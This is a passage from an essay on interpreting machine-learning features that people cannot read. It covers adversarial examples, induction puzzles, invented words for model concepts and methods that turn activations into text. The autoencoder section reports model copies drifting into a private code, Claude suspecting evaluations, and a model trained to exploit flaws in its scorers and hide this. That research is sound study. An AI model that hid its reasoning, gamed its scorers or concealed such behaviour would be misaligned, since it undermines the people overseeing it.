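This is a good answer when the descriptions are compatible, as with "Einstein" and "famous German scientist", which can both be useful labels at different levels of detail. It is less convincing for the XOR network, where the two accounts imply different effects of changing neuron 1, and one of them is wrong.

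### Narrowing the choice

The most common restriction is to allow only simple translations, usually linear ones. Sutter and colleagues' theorem then no longer applies. This restriction works much like the one to natural properties and has the same weakness, because researchers need a reason to think that networks store information in that form. A linear method will miss anything a network stores non-linearly, but researchers who allow non-linear translations have no principled point at which to stop. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and do not claim to solve it. The linear scores followed the model's own performance, which tempted them to prefer linear translations, but they could not turn this into a formal argument. Even linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task.

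Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always leave just one either. Méloux and colleagues found that more than one circuit remained when they preferred smaller ones, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for an entirely different one just because it uses one more neuron.

Testing on new inputs is a better way to tell whether the translation, rather than the model, produces the match. In the main experiment, Sutter and colleagues tested their translations on new sentences, but the same names could appear in training and in the test. When they used different names for the test, they could no longer match the algorithm to the random model. The fully trained model still matched it perfectly with a non-linear translation and fairly well with a linear one. The theorem guarantees that a suitable translation exists, but not that one can learn it from some examples and apply it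 to others.

A simpler task also showed signs of this limit. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to compare two pairs of number lists, then tried to match the network to an algorithm that starts by copying the first list. A non-linear translation scored over 99% on its training examples when there were 1,000 of them, but never above 55% when there were 1.28 million, apparently because it was not complex enough to memorise them all.

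Researchers can also only tell competing explanations of a feature apart if they can observe or produce variation that separates them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, in the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but only one of which is magnetised. Only a magnet reveals the difference. Explanations that no available test can distinguish form an equivalence class, and researchers can use the evidence to identify the class but not which member is correct. For example, if positive reviews in the data are always about films and negative ones always about restaurants, no amount of such data will show whether a latent stands for sentiment or topic.

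Stability across training runs helps researchers choose between latents, but it doesn't determine what each one stands for. If the hospital latent reappears in every dictionary, it is less likely to be an accident of training, but it could still stand for either illness or the ward's template.

### What makes a feature stand for something?

Williams and colleagues distinguish two things that researchers call a "feature". The vehicle is the part of the network that carries a representation, such as a direction in the activations. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Circuits and dictionaries do not settle what the vehicles are. The hospital latent raises a different question, because people may agree on the vehicle and still disagree about whether its content is illness or a template.

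The simplest philosophical account of content is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, which is close to what a probe measures. This account is too broad, because the hospital latent carries information about the illness, the template, and anything else correlated with them.

Many philosophers therefore also require the system to use the information. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, for instance, argued that a state which tracks whether a sentence is true is not a belief unless it also leads the system to act accordingly. On this account, PolarBERT's bright-clean latent could represent "bright and clean" for the uncertainty head, which relies on it, but nothing for the direction head, which hardly uses it.

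Other accounts appeal to history, holding that a state represents what it developed to respond to, through evolution in an animal or training in a network. A frog snaps at any small, dark, moving thing, but in the wild these are usually flies, and catching them keeps it alive. Philosophers still disagree about whether the frog's brain represents flies, food, or small, dark, moving things. The hospital latent raises the same difficulty. If the ward that uses the template treats the sickest patients, training may have favoured the latent because it tracked the template, which helped only because those patients were ill.

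Other accounts explain representation in terms of groups of states. A map represents a city because distances on the map correspond to distances in the city, and the states inside a network might represent a set of things in the same way. Newman's objection applies here too, since there is nearly always some correspondence between two sets of the same size. One can avoid it by counting only the relations between internal states that affect what the network does.

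None of these accounts requires people to have a word for what a feature stands for. An unreadable feature could therefore stand for something definite, and its causes, effects and training could determine what that is. Researchers have only part of this evidence for PolarBERT's most sensitive axis. They know that moving the summary along the axis changes the estimated direction, but they do not know which properties of a neutrino event move the summary along it.

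## Is an unreadable feature that predicts well a discovery or an artefact?

An unreadable feature may predict well because it tracks something in the world that people cannot perceive, or because a camera, a dataset or the network produces a side effect that happens to correlate with the right answer. Researchers have debated these two possibilities at length for image classifiers, which are networks that label what is in a picture.

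The argument grew out of adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network get them wrong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes an early case in which a network labelled a picture "panda" and then, after a change too small for people to notice, labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Many researchers assumed that such errors came from random noise that the network had memorised during training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that they can come from faint patterns that do help to predict what a picture shows.

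### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that assigns a number to a picture. If there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful when its value multiplied by the label is positive on average. It is robust if this average stays positive even when an adversary alters every picture, within a small limit, to make the product as low as possible.

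For example, a feature for pointed ears might average 0.8 on ordinary pictures and still average 0.7 after an adversary's attack, so it would be robust. A feature for a faint texture might average 0.5 on ordinary pictures but −0.4 after an attack, so it would be useful but non-robust.

This definition does not mention people. Ilyas and colleagues infer that people cannot make sense of non-robust features because such small changes can reverse them. Someone with the right instrument might still be able to describe one, so a non-robust feature is not necessarily unreadable.

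To find out whether non-robust features are enough to recognise things, the researchers built a training set in which only those features fit the labels. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 in the normal way.
2. For each training picture, they picked a class at random. For a picture of a dog, this might be "cat".
3. They altered the pixels slightly until the classifier labelled the picture "cat". To a person, it still showed a dog.
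4. They labelled the altered picture "cat" and trained a new classifier on thousands of pictures made like this.
5. They tested the new classifier on normal, unaltered pictures with their true labels.

A person looking through the new training set would see no connection between the pictures and their labels. Yet the new classifier correctly labelled 63.3% of the normal test pictures, where guessing would get 10%.

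One worry is that the alterations added a trace of visible cat features. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small amount of accuracy. A second version of the experiment is less open to the worry. The researchers chose the new class by a fixed rule, so that, for example, every altered dog got the label "frog". The visible features now predicted the training labels, but anyone who relied on them would call every dog in the test set a frog. The new classifier still got 43.7% right. The researchers found the same pattern on a restricted version of ImageNet, another photograph collection:

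| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns features because they help classify pictures that neither classifier has seen, which a chance pattern in the first classifier's training set would not do. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour ears or a tail over an invisible pattern that predicts equally well.

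The idea also explains why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, since networks trained on similar pictures are likely to learn the same faint patterns. The researchers trained five network designs on the altered pictures. The designs that learned the most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

### Alien perception or lens flare

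Buckner, a philosopher, accepts these results but doubts they show that the patterns are real properties of cats and dogs. He thinks the debate has relied too heavily on a choice between signal and noise. An artefact is neither, because it is often useful for prediction, unlike noise, but comes at least partly from the method of recording or processing.

Buckner's simplest example is lens flare. The bright spots it leaves in a photograph carry information about the sun's position and strength, but someone standing in the scene would not see them. Their appearance depends on the lens as much as on the sun. Buckner also recalls a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged pattern that drifts across a person's vision. He had auras nowhere else during his stay, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was cycling through that forest, even though the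 aura was not a property of the forest.

The Gibbs phenomenon is closer to what a network does. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but doesn't remove it. The overshoot is an accurate guide to where the jump is, but not to the signal's value there.

However, a feature is not an artefact just because people cannot recognise it. Many animals have a type of colour receptor that most people lack. A bird with this receptor may see strong contrasts in plumage that looks plain and dark to most people, and those contrasts may determine whether a mating display succeeds. Buckner speculates that networks that predict protein structures might likewise rely on real "interaction fingerprints", complex patterns spread across the whole protein chain.

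People may also recognise more than they seem to. Buckner cites experiments by Zhou and Firestone, who showed people nonsense images that networks confidently label as ordinary objects. When asked which label a computer would choose, people picked the network's label much more often than chance would predict. The experiments show that a pattern can look meaningless until someone asks the right question about it, although these images were different from the faint alterations that Ilyas and colleagues studied.

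Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on what people want to know. In the hospital example, one ward's template is really in the notes, and it is an artefact only for someone who wants to measure illness. It enters when staff write the notes, while other artefacts, like the Gibbs overshoot, enter during processing. Training a different network on the same notes might remove an artefact of processing, but the template would remain.

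### Green, grue and the hospital latent

Buckner connects the question to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's new riddle of induction. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green. If "grue" means green before some future time t and blue after it, every emerald examined so far is also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but after t emeralds would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

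Goodman called a predicate "projectible" if people may extend it from past cases to new ones. "Green" is projectible and "grue" (green before a time t and blue after it) is not, but it is hard to say why. The mention of a time in the definition of "grue" doesn't explain the difference, because which definitions need a time depends on which words we start with. Someone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before t and green after it) has to define "green" as grue before t and bleen after it. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in how they classify things, which might be a historical accident.

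The hospital latent raises the same problem. Suppose it has picked out returning patients in every batch of notes so far. This record fits equally well with the claim that the latent predicts returns and the claim that it does so only until the ward changes its template. More notes from before the change would support both claims.

W. V. Quine replied to Goodman that entrenchment has an evolutionary explanation. Evolution shaped human perception to respond to properties that helped people's ancestors survive, so the properties that seem natural to people have a record of success. This is some reason to trust "green", but no reason to trust a feature that people cannot perceive.

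Buckner points out that Quine's reply does not show that unnatural predicates fail either. Quine expected mature sciences to give up the intuitive sense of similarity and keep whichever predicates worked best. Someone who follows Quine should be willing to use an inscrutable feature if it improves prediction and control.

One could defend a network's features much as Quine defended "green", because training selects features that have worked, though it selects them on only one collection of data. Ilyas and colleagues tested their classifiers on pictures from the same collection they trained on, so the 63.3% shows that the invisible patterns project to more pictures of the same kind, but not whether they project to pictures from other cameras.

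### Clever Hans and Actually Smart Hans

In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but he was responding to small, unintended movements by the person asking. Machine-learning researchers use his name for networks that succeed by using cues that don't predict well outside their training and test data. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes the opposite case, in which scientists train a network on a vast dataset they understand poorly, and it succeeds by tracking features that also predict well in new cases. People cannot easily recognise these features, and nobody yet has a concept for them.

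Boge's main example is AlphaFold2, Google's protein model. In a 2020 competition, it predicted two-thirds of the test structures to within the accuracy of laboratory measurements. Boge quotes a staff member of Foldit, an online protein-folding project, who said the earlier AlphaFold had improved people's ability to predict a structure from a sequence but had not directly increased their understanding of how the two are related.

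Boge introduces functional concept proxies to explain how a network could manage this. He starts from a modest account of concepts that allows even animals to have them. A dog may treat one companion sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and another always as a threat. We can explain this by supposing that the dog has concepts of both companions, of hunting partners and of threats, and combines them in different ways. These concepts are fairly stable, but experience can revise them, and an animal can use them when what they represent is absent.

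A functional concept proxy is a part of a network that gives it abilities similar to, or greater than, those a concept gives a person. In some circumstances it fails in ways that reveal it is a stand-in for a concept. Boge does not call these parts concepts, partly because there is little evidence that present networks are conscious. He does not claim that every network must develop proxies. He identifies a proxy by the abilities it provides, so a network can have one for something that no human language has a word for.

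Boge's two kinds of Hans differ in whether the feature keeps predicting in new cases, while Buckner's distinction is about where the feature comes from. The two distinctions do not always match. A lens flare predicts the sun's position in every sunny photograph taken through the same lens, even though it is an artefact. The ward's template is real, but it stops predicting returns as soon as staff at other wards adopt it. Predicting well on new cases therefore does not make a feature a discovery about patients, and a real feature can still be unsafe to rely on.

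### Shortcuts, bugs and interference

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that a truly useful feature should be useful under many training methods, so success under one proves little. For example, if someone adds a meaningless mark to every picture of one class, a classifier will learn to rely on the mark.

They made one set of pictures with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set in four ways: with labels, by matching altered versions of the same picture, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing added noise. They then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the same method's accuracy with normal pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four scores was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Under ordinary training with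 labels, the corresponding figures from Ilyas and colleagues were 0.85 and 0.82.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method. Consistent with this, adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. But three of the four methods do not use labels, so their training does little to preserve a faint pattern that is mainly useful for predicting a label. The low scores of these three methods show that they miss the pattern, which could still be a real property of the pictures.

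Some adversarial examples do seem to be bugs. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) made adversarial examples for one network and showed them to four copies trained from different random starting weights. If the copies reacted as they would to a real picture of the wrong class, the researchers inferred that the alteration used a pattern in the data. If the copies hardly reacted, the researchers called it an adversarial bug, a weakness specific to the first network's weights. A sizeable share of the smallest successful alterations were bugs, while larger ones mostly used patterns that the copies shared.

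Bugs, the adversarial examples built not to affect other copies of the model, were also fragile. Randomly flipping, cropping, rotating or recolouring the pictures returned 86% of them to the correct label, while ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time.

A third explanation is superposition. The directions of features in superposition overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Suppose the direction for "cat" has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the directions of 100 unrelated features. Increasing the activation of each by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the network's reading for "cat", even if the picture contains nothing like a cat.

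Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks easier to attack, using small networks where they could control it. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, a strong attack raised the average number of active SAE latents in the last layer they studied from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by activating many features at once. Because they could not control superposition in ResNet18, they could not determine how much of its vulnerability comes from superposition.

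Gorton and Lewis also suggest that the alterations to the mislabelled pictures might carry combinations of ordinary, useful features in a form too faint to see. The classifier that Ilyas and colleagues used to make the alterations had already learned what cats look like, so a new classifier could learn about cats from these pictures without relying on any hidden property of cats. Gorton and Lewis do not test this explanation directly. If it is right, the patterns look meaningless because they are mixtures, and researchers might be able to read them by separating the parts.

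### How to tell a discovery from an artefact

Buckner recommends borrowing triangulation from sociology. Because no single survey method is fully trustworthy, sociologists ask the same question in several ways and place more trust in an answer that keeps coming up. Similarly, AI researchers would train networks of different designs on the same data and check whether the same feature appears. This would catch the blind spots that Crawford and colleagues found, but it can miss an artefact that all the networks share.

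Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, show how attacks can succeed without exploiting a real pattern that people have missed. They invented a task in which each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. They could therefore calculate the right answer even after an attack, which ruled out a hidden property that the network was using and people had missed. Attacks succeeded when the network had fewer internal dimensions than classes, but all 1,000 attempts failed when it had as many dimensions as classes.

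The researchers then attacked one network and tried the same alterations on others trained from different random starts. When the inputs were independent of one another, 5% of the attacks transferred, compared with 98% when the inputs were correlated in a way that forced every network to arrange its features alike. Agreement between networks is therefore weak evidence of a discovery unless the networks differ in whatever might produce the artefact. Buckner made the related point that researchers who do not know the cause of an artefact do not know what to vary.

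New data can expose artefacts from one camera or one collection. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the mislabelling experiment with five sets of medical images. A classifier trained only on non-robust features reached 59% on tissue images (chance is 11%) and 82% at detecting pneumonia in chest images (chance is 50%). When the researchers tested their classifiers on blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded images, the non-robust features did only slightly better than chance in four of the five sets.

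They also compared normal classifiers with ones trained to resist adversarial examples, which rely mainly on robust features:

| Classifier | Tissue images, normal | Tissue images, degraded | Retinal scans, normal | Retinal scans, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 88.6% | 24.9% | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Trained to resist attacks | 76.1% | 45.8% | 72.6% | 60.9% |

The non-robust features thus seem to help on familiar images and hurt on degraded ones. This is a good reason for a hospital to be careful with them, but it does not show that they are artefacts, because blurring an image also destroys real, fine details of the tissue. Mouton and colleagues suggest testing on images from independent sources. This would be more informative, because a feature that still predicted disease in images from other hospitals would be unlikely to come from one hospital's scanner.

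Testing a feature on a new task can separate explanations that testing it on a new dataset cannot. If the hospital latent tracks illness, it should also help predict blood test results among patients on a single ward, where every note uses the same template. If it tracks only the template, it should not help.

Buckner's next test is to intervene in the world. Removing a latent from a network shows what the network uses, but it does not change the patients or proteins the network makes predictions about. Likewise, taking medicine for a migraine aura would not change the forest. But if scientists could use an interaction fingerprint to make a protein fold in a chosen way, they would have strong evidence that the fingerprint is real.

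But a real property can fail this test, because it may predict an outcome without causing it. Changing the ward's template, for example, would not make anyone healthier. Buckner suspects that the test is too strict for some sciences. It is also hard to apply to an unreadable feature, because researchers do not know what to change. Where the data are simulated, as with PolarBERT's unnamed axis, researchers could at least change one property of an event at a time and see how the event's position on the axis changes.

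The most direct evidence that something is an artefact is an explanation of how it arises. Image-generating networks used to leave faint checkerboard patterns in their output. Researchers traced these patterns to the size of the steps in which the network builds up an image, and a different method of enlarging the image reduced them. A simpler check is to look for the same feature in an untrained network, as Heap and colleagues did with latents, because training cannot have produced a feature that appears there.

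Stevinson and colleagues give an account of this kind for their invented task. They calculated the best possible attack from the way a network arranged its features. The attacks they found pointed in nearly the same direction as the calculated ones, with an average cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97.

The account explains less about image classifiers. The researchers used the final layer's overlaps to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. The predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.89 when a CIFAR-10 classifier's ten classes were compressed into two dimensions, but at only 0.16 with ten dimensions. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but need not be the only cause, so patterns of the kind Ilyas and colleagues described may also contribute.

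## Can people learn the concepts that a model uses?

People may be able to learn what a feature tracks even if nobody can describe it yet. Researchers have invented words for a model's concepts, trained language models to describe their own activations, and taught people a network's concepts by showing them examples.

### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that the main obstacle to understanding AI is a lack of shared words. They assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. For example, AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol surprised top players. AlphaGo may have chosen it because of a general pattern that people had never considered and have still not identified.

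A new word would let people refer to a pattern that a model uses before they fully understand it. Chess players say "fork" or "pin" instead of describing the arrangement of pieces every time. New words also combine with old ones, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". And they discourage people from assuming that a machine's concept is the same as their own. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new name, to remind people that it probably differs from what they mean by sentiment. A new name might also have helped with BERT's neuron 221, which seemed to represent the meanings of songs until researchers tested it on novels.

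They consider the objection that models will come to share human concepts as they improve. They reply that the gap between human and model concepts may have seemed to narrow while models were approaching human ability, but superhuman systems will probably widen it. They also consider the objection that a complete map of a network's features and circuits would be enough. They reply that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm and still don't understand how it works.

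The most important objection is that people can already describe anything with the words they have, if they use enough of them. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that long descriptions make communication impractical, as they would if we had no word for "house". This reply works for the hospital latent that takes three hundred clauses to describe, but not for a latent that nobody can describe, because a name alone doesn't explain what the latent responds to. Hewitt and colleagues recognize this, and add that people can learn a new concept only if it lies just beyond what they already understand. Until people can learn the concept, a word for it would be much like one of Carnap's theoretical terms, useful but with only part of its meaning fixed, though Hewitt and colleagues don't make this comparison.

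They also trained new words for Gemma. One replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length. With it, many of Gemma's answers to the test questions met the length limits, whereas none had before. Another was meant to make its answers more varied. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. Its guesses varied far more with the new word.

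Both of these words teach a human concept to a model. A third experiment instead tried to teach people one of the model's concepts. Gemma scored its own answers out of five, and the researchers trained a word for "good" on the difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. Asked for one that was extremely not "good", it refused on safety grounds. On average, it scored the "good" kind of answer 3.8 and the not "good" kind 3.2. People can learn from this that Gemma rates refusals poorly, but they could also have learned that by reading the scores.

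### How a model learns a new word

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before the first layer processes it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, add a word by training one new embedding:

1. They add a token that appears in no existing text and give it the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "single".
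2. They collect questions with two answers each. One answer shows the concept, such as flattery, and the other is the model's usual kind of answer.
3. They add a request to each question, such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap.
4. They adjust the new embedding to make the first answer more probable, both in itself and compared with the second. Every other number in the model stays the same.
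5. They ask the model, in ordinary language, what the new word means.

Training does not include a description of the concept, but after Gemma 3 learned a word for incorrect answers, it wrote that such answers show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

Hewitt and colleagues check descriptions like this with plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word in the prompt with the description and measure how much this closes the gap between the model's usual answers and the training answers. For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for a "single sentence" word averaged 1.2. When asked for synonyms of this word, Gemma gave "statement". When the prompt asked for "a statement answer", Gemma's answers averaged 7.0 sentences, which closes (42.9 − 7.0) / (42.9 − 1.2) = 86% of the gap.

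They also asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condense the replies into a longer description. The table gives the percentage of the gap that each version closed:

| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best of the main synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
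| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The longer descriptions work nearly as well as the new words for most concepts, but a high score doesn't mean a description is accurate. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, yet it is an instruction to reply with a randomly selected word or a random string of characters. The training answers came from a prompt for factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. The description still scores well because random characters also count as a wrong answer.

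Some of the synonyms may reflect the starting point of training more than what the embedding learned. The words for flattery and for frequent use of "like" both started from "single". Gemma gave "unmatched", "unrivaled" and "unique" as synonyms for the flattery word, and "solitary", "lone" and "isolated" for the "like" word.

### Words that work only on models

In an early experiment, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence word. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, and its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because people see no connection between them, but they have a similar effect on models.

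Gemma's reply also falsely described the new word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", yet one of the synonyms it gave on that basis worked. Someone who read only "lack" would not guess that the concept was brevity. Plug-in evaluation can therefore identify words that control a model without showing that those words explain anything to a person.

The researchers could already define all seven concepts in the table, so they could tell when a description was wrong. In a further experiment, they trained a word for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. This is closer to a concept without a human name. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when asked with the new word, compared with 28% when given five examples in the prompt instead. People can use the word to control a property they would struggle to describe, but they can't learn what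 those answers have in common from this control alone.

### Turning activations into text

Another approach is to train a model to describe its activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of the language model being studied. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only this text and tries to rebuild the activation.

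This resembles an SAE with text in place of the list of latents. If h is the activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, the share of variation explained is:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The researchers first train both copies on summaries written by another model, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then reward the verbalizer for text that helps the reconstructor, and train the reconstructor on that text. The final scores are 0.6 to 0.8 for three of Anthropic's Claude models.

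This reward does not require the text to make sense to people. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled even as the score rose, so the two copies had developed something like a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished versions for a subtler code by reordering the points in each description, paraphrasing it, or translating it into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

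The descriptions can also reveal things people would not have thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Its descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, as if the user's first language were Russian. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found questions that had been translated into English but were paired with answers still in the original language.

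However, each of these descriptions applies to a whole activation. The researchers cannot tell which part of the activation led to a particular phrase, so a good description doesn't show what any one latent represents.

### Catching an invented description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer's descriptions often contained false claims about the text, and that these did not become noticeably rarer with training. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a specific source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and true claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to determine whether any single claim is true.

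People can check a description's claims about the text by reading the text. Claims about what the model is planning or assuming are harder to check. One way is to edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one test, Claude was about to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, changed the carrots and rhymes to match, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference to Claude's activation. Claude switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the new lines were odd.

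This might only show that adding "mouse" makes a model write "mouse". A second test is less open to that objection. The prompt asked for an odd number but also contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and Claude usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, Claude gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not add the word "odd". The original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

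Researchers can also change the situation and check that the descriptions change with it. For example, Claude may suspect that it is being tested without writing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions mentioned a test more often during evaluations than during ordinary use. When they rewrote the evaluation prompts to be more realistic, the mentions usually became less frequent and never became more frequent. These results support using the descriptions to compare Claude's suspicion across situations. They don't show how strong the suspicion is, and the descriptions can miss it entirely. In one evaluation, Claude wrote that it suspected a test, but the descriptions of the tokens right next to that remark did not mention the suspicion.

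A stricter check uses a model whose hidden behavior the researchers already know. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this. AI agents investigating the model with the verbalizer could identify the hidden cause without seeing any of its training data. SAEs did not reliably help the agents. But descriptions from a verbalizer trained on a later layer mentioned specific flaws and never the general idea behind them.

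These checks would all work less well for a concept that nobody has. People recognised "mouse", "Russian" and "test", so they knew what to edit, what to vary and what to look for in the training data. If a verbalizer described an unreadable feature in unfamiliar terms, people would first have to turn the description into a testable prediction.

### What a model cannot put into words

Reconstruction from text leaves 20–40% of the variation unexplained. A longer description or a better verbalizer might capture some of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information may also be "unverbalizable", meaning that the model cannot express it in language. For example, a model with a planted hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other methods can detect it.

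*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), also from Anthropic, tries to separate what a model could report from everything else. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change to the activation would affect the model's final activation, at that token and at later ones. They average the result over a thousand texts to get a table of numbers, J. To read an activation h, they compute a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

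scores = W × norm(J h)

W is the table the model normally uses to turn its final activation into token scores, and "norm" rescales the numbers before W is applied. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point. Each token therefore has its own direction in each layer. The researchers treat the verbalizable part of an activation as the closest match they can get by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

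The verbalizable part of a model's activations is small but important. Researchers recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations when it was about to talk about a concept, such as a particular sport, and subtracted the average for other concepts. Only about 6–7% of the variation in what remained was verbalizable. They then asked Claude to think of an item and name it, and swapped its internal representation of that item for that of another. Swapping only the verbalizable part put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped only the much larger remainder.

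Claude can still use information outside the verbalizable part. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, Claude continued a text whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its own lines in the right place, although no numbers appeared among the top-scoring tokens. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and changing them changed Claude's answer.

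People may still be able to read a feature that a model cannot report. Line length is easy to describe, and so are many of the grammatical and bookkeeping features that the workspace study found outside the verbalizable part. Sun and colleagues had found similar features among dense latents by examining the network rather than asking the model.

The method is also poorly suited to finding concepts that have no name, because each direction it looks for belongs to a single token. Even "prompt injection", a way of hiding instructions in a text, shows up only as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". A concept without a word might appear as several loosely related tokens, or not at all. The researchers could not interpret the highest-scoring tokens at some positions, and they do not know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or something meaningful that they did not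 recognise. The 6–7% figure has the same limitation, since the remainder may include concepts that the model could express in a phrase.

### Learning a concept from examples

These methods need a network that can use language, which excludes PolarBERT, Boltz-1, and AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. But people can sometimes learn a concept from examples alone.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, developed a way to extract concepts from AlphaZero and looked for ones that chess players didn't already know but could learn. They represented each concept by a set of chess positions that illustrate it, and used these to teach four grandmasters. All four got better at solving such positions. The four were exceptionally strong players, and Hewitt and colleagues point out that each had won a world championship title of some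 kind.

The grandmasters' improvement suggests that people can learn some of what AlphaZero has learned, even though they had not discovered it in centuries of play. But a player might find the right move more often without being able to say what the positions have in common, just as the nurses could sort discharge notes without naming the pattern.

Four people are too few to estimate how much such teaching usually helps, and the result may not apply to weaker players, who have more to learn before they can understand these concepts. Better scores also don't prove that the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concept. Any set of positions has several things in common, so they could have improved by noticing a simpler pattern that usually leads to the same move. Testing them on new positions where the simpler pattern and AlphaZero's concept lead to different moves would help show which one they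 learned.

Physicists could try something similar with PolarBERT. They could study simulated neutrino events from opposite ends of its most sensitive axis, then try to sort new events that differ in brightness, depth and the other listed properties. If they succeeded, they would have learned to recognise something PolarBERT uses, even if they had no word for it.

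## Can there be understanding of a feature that nobody can read?

Philosophers of science disagree about whether people who can recognise a feature but cannot describe it understand it.

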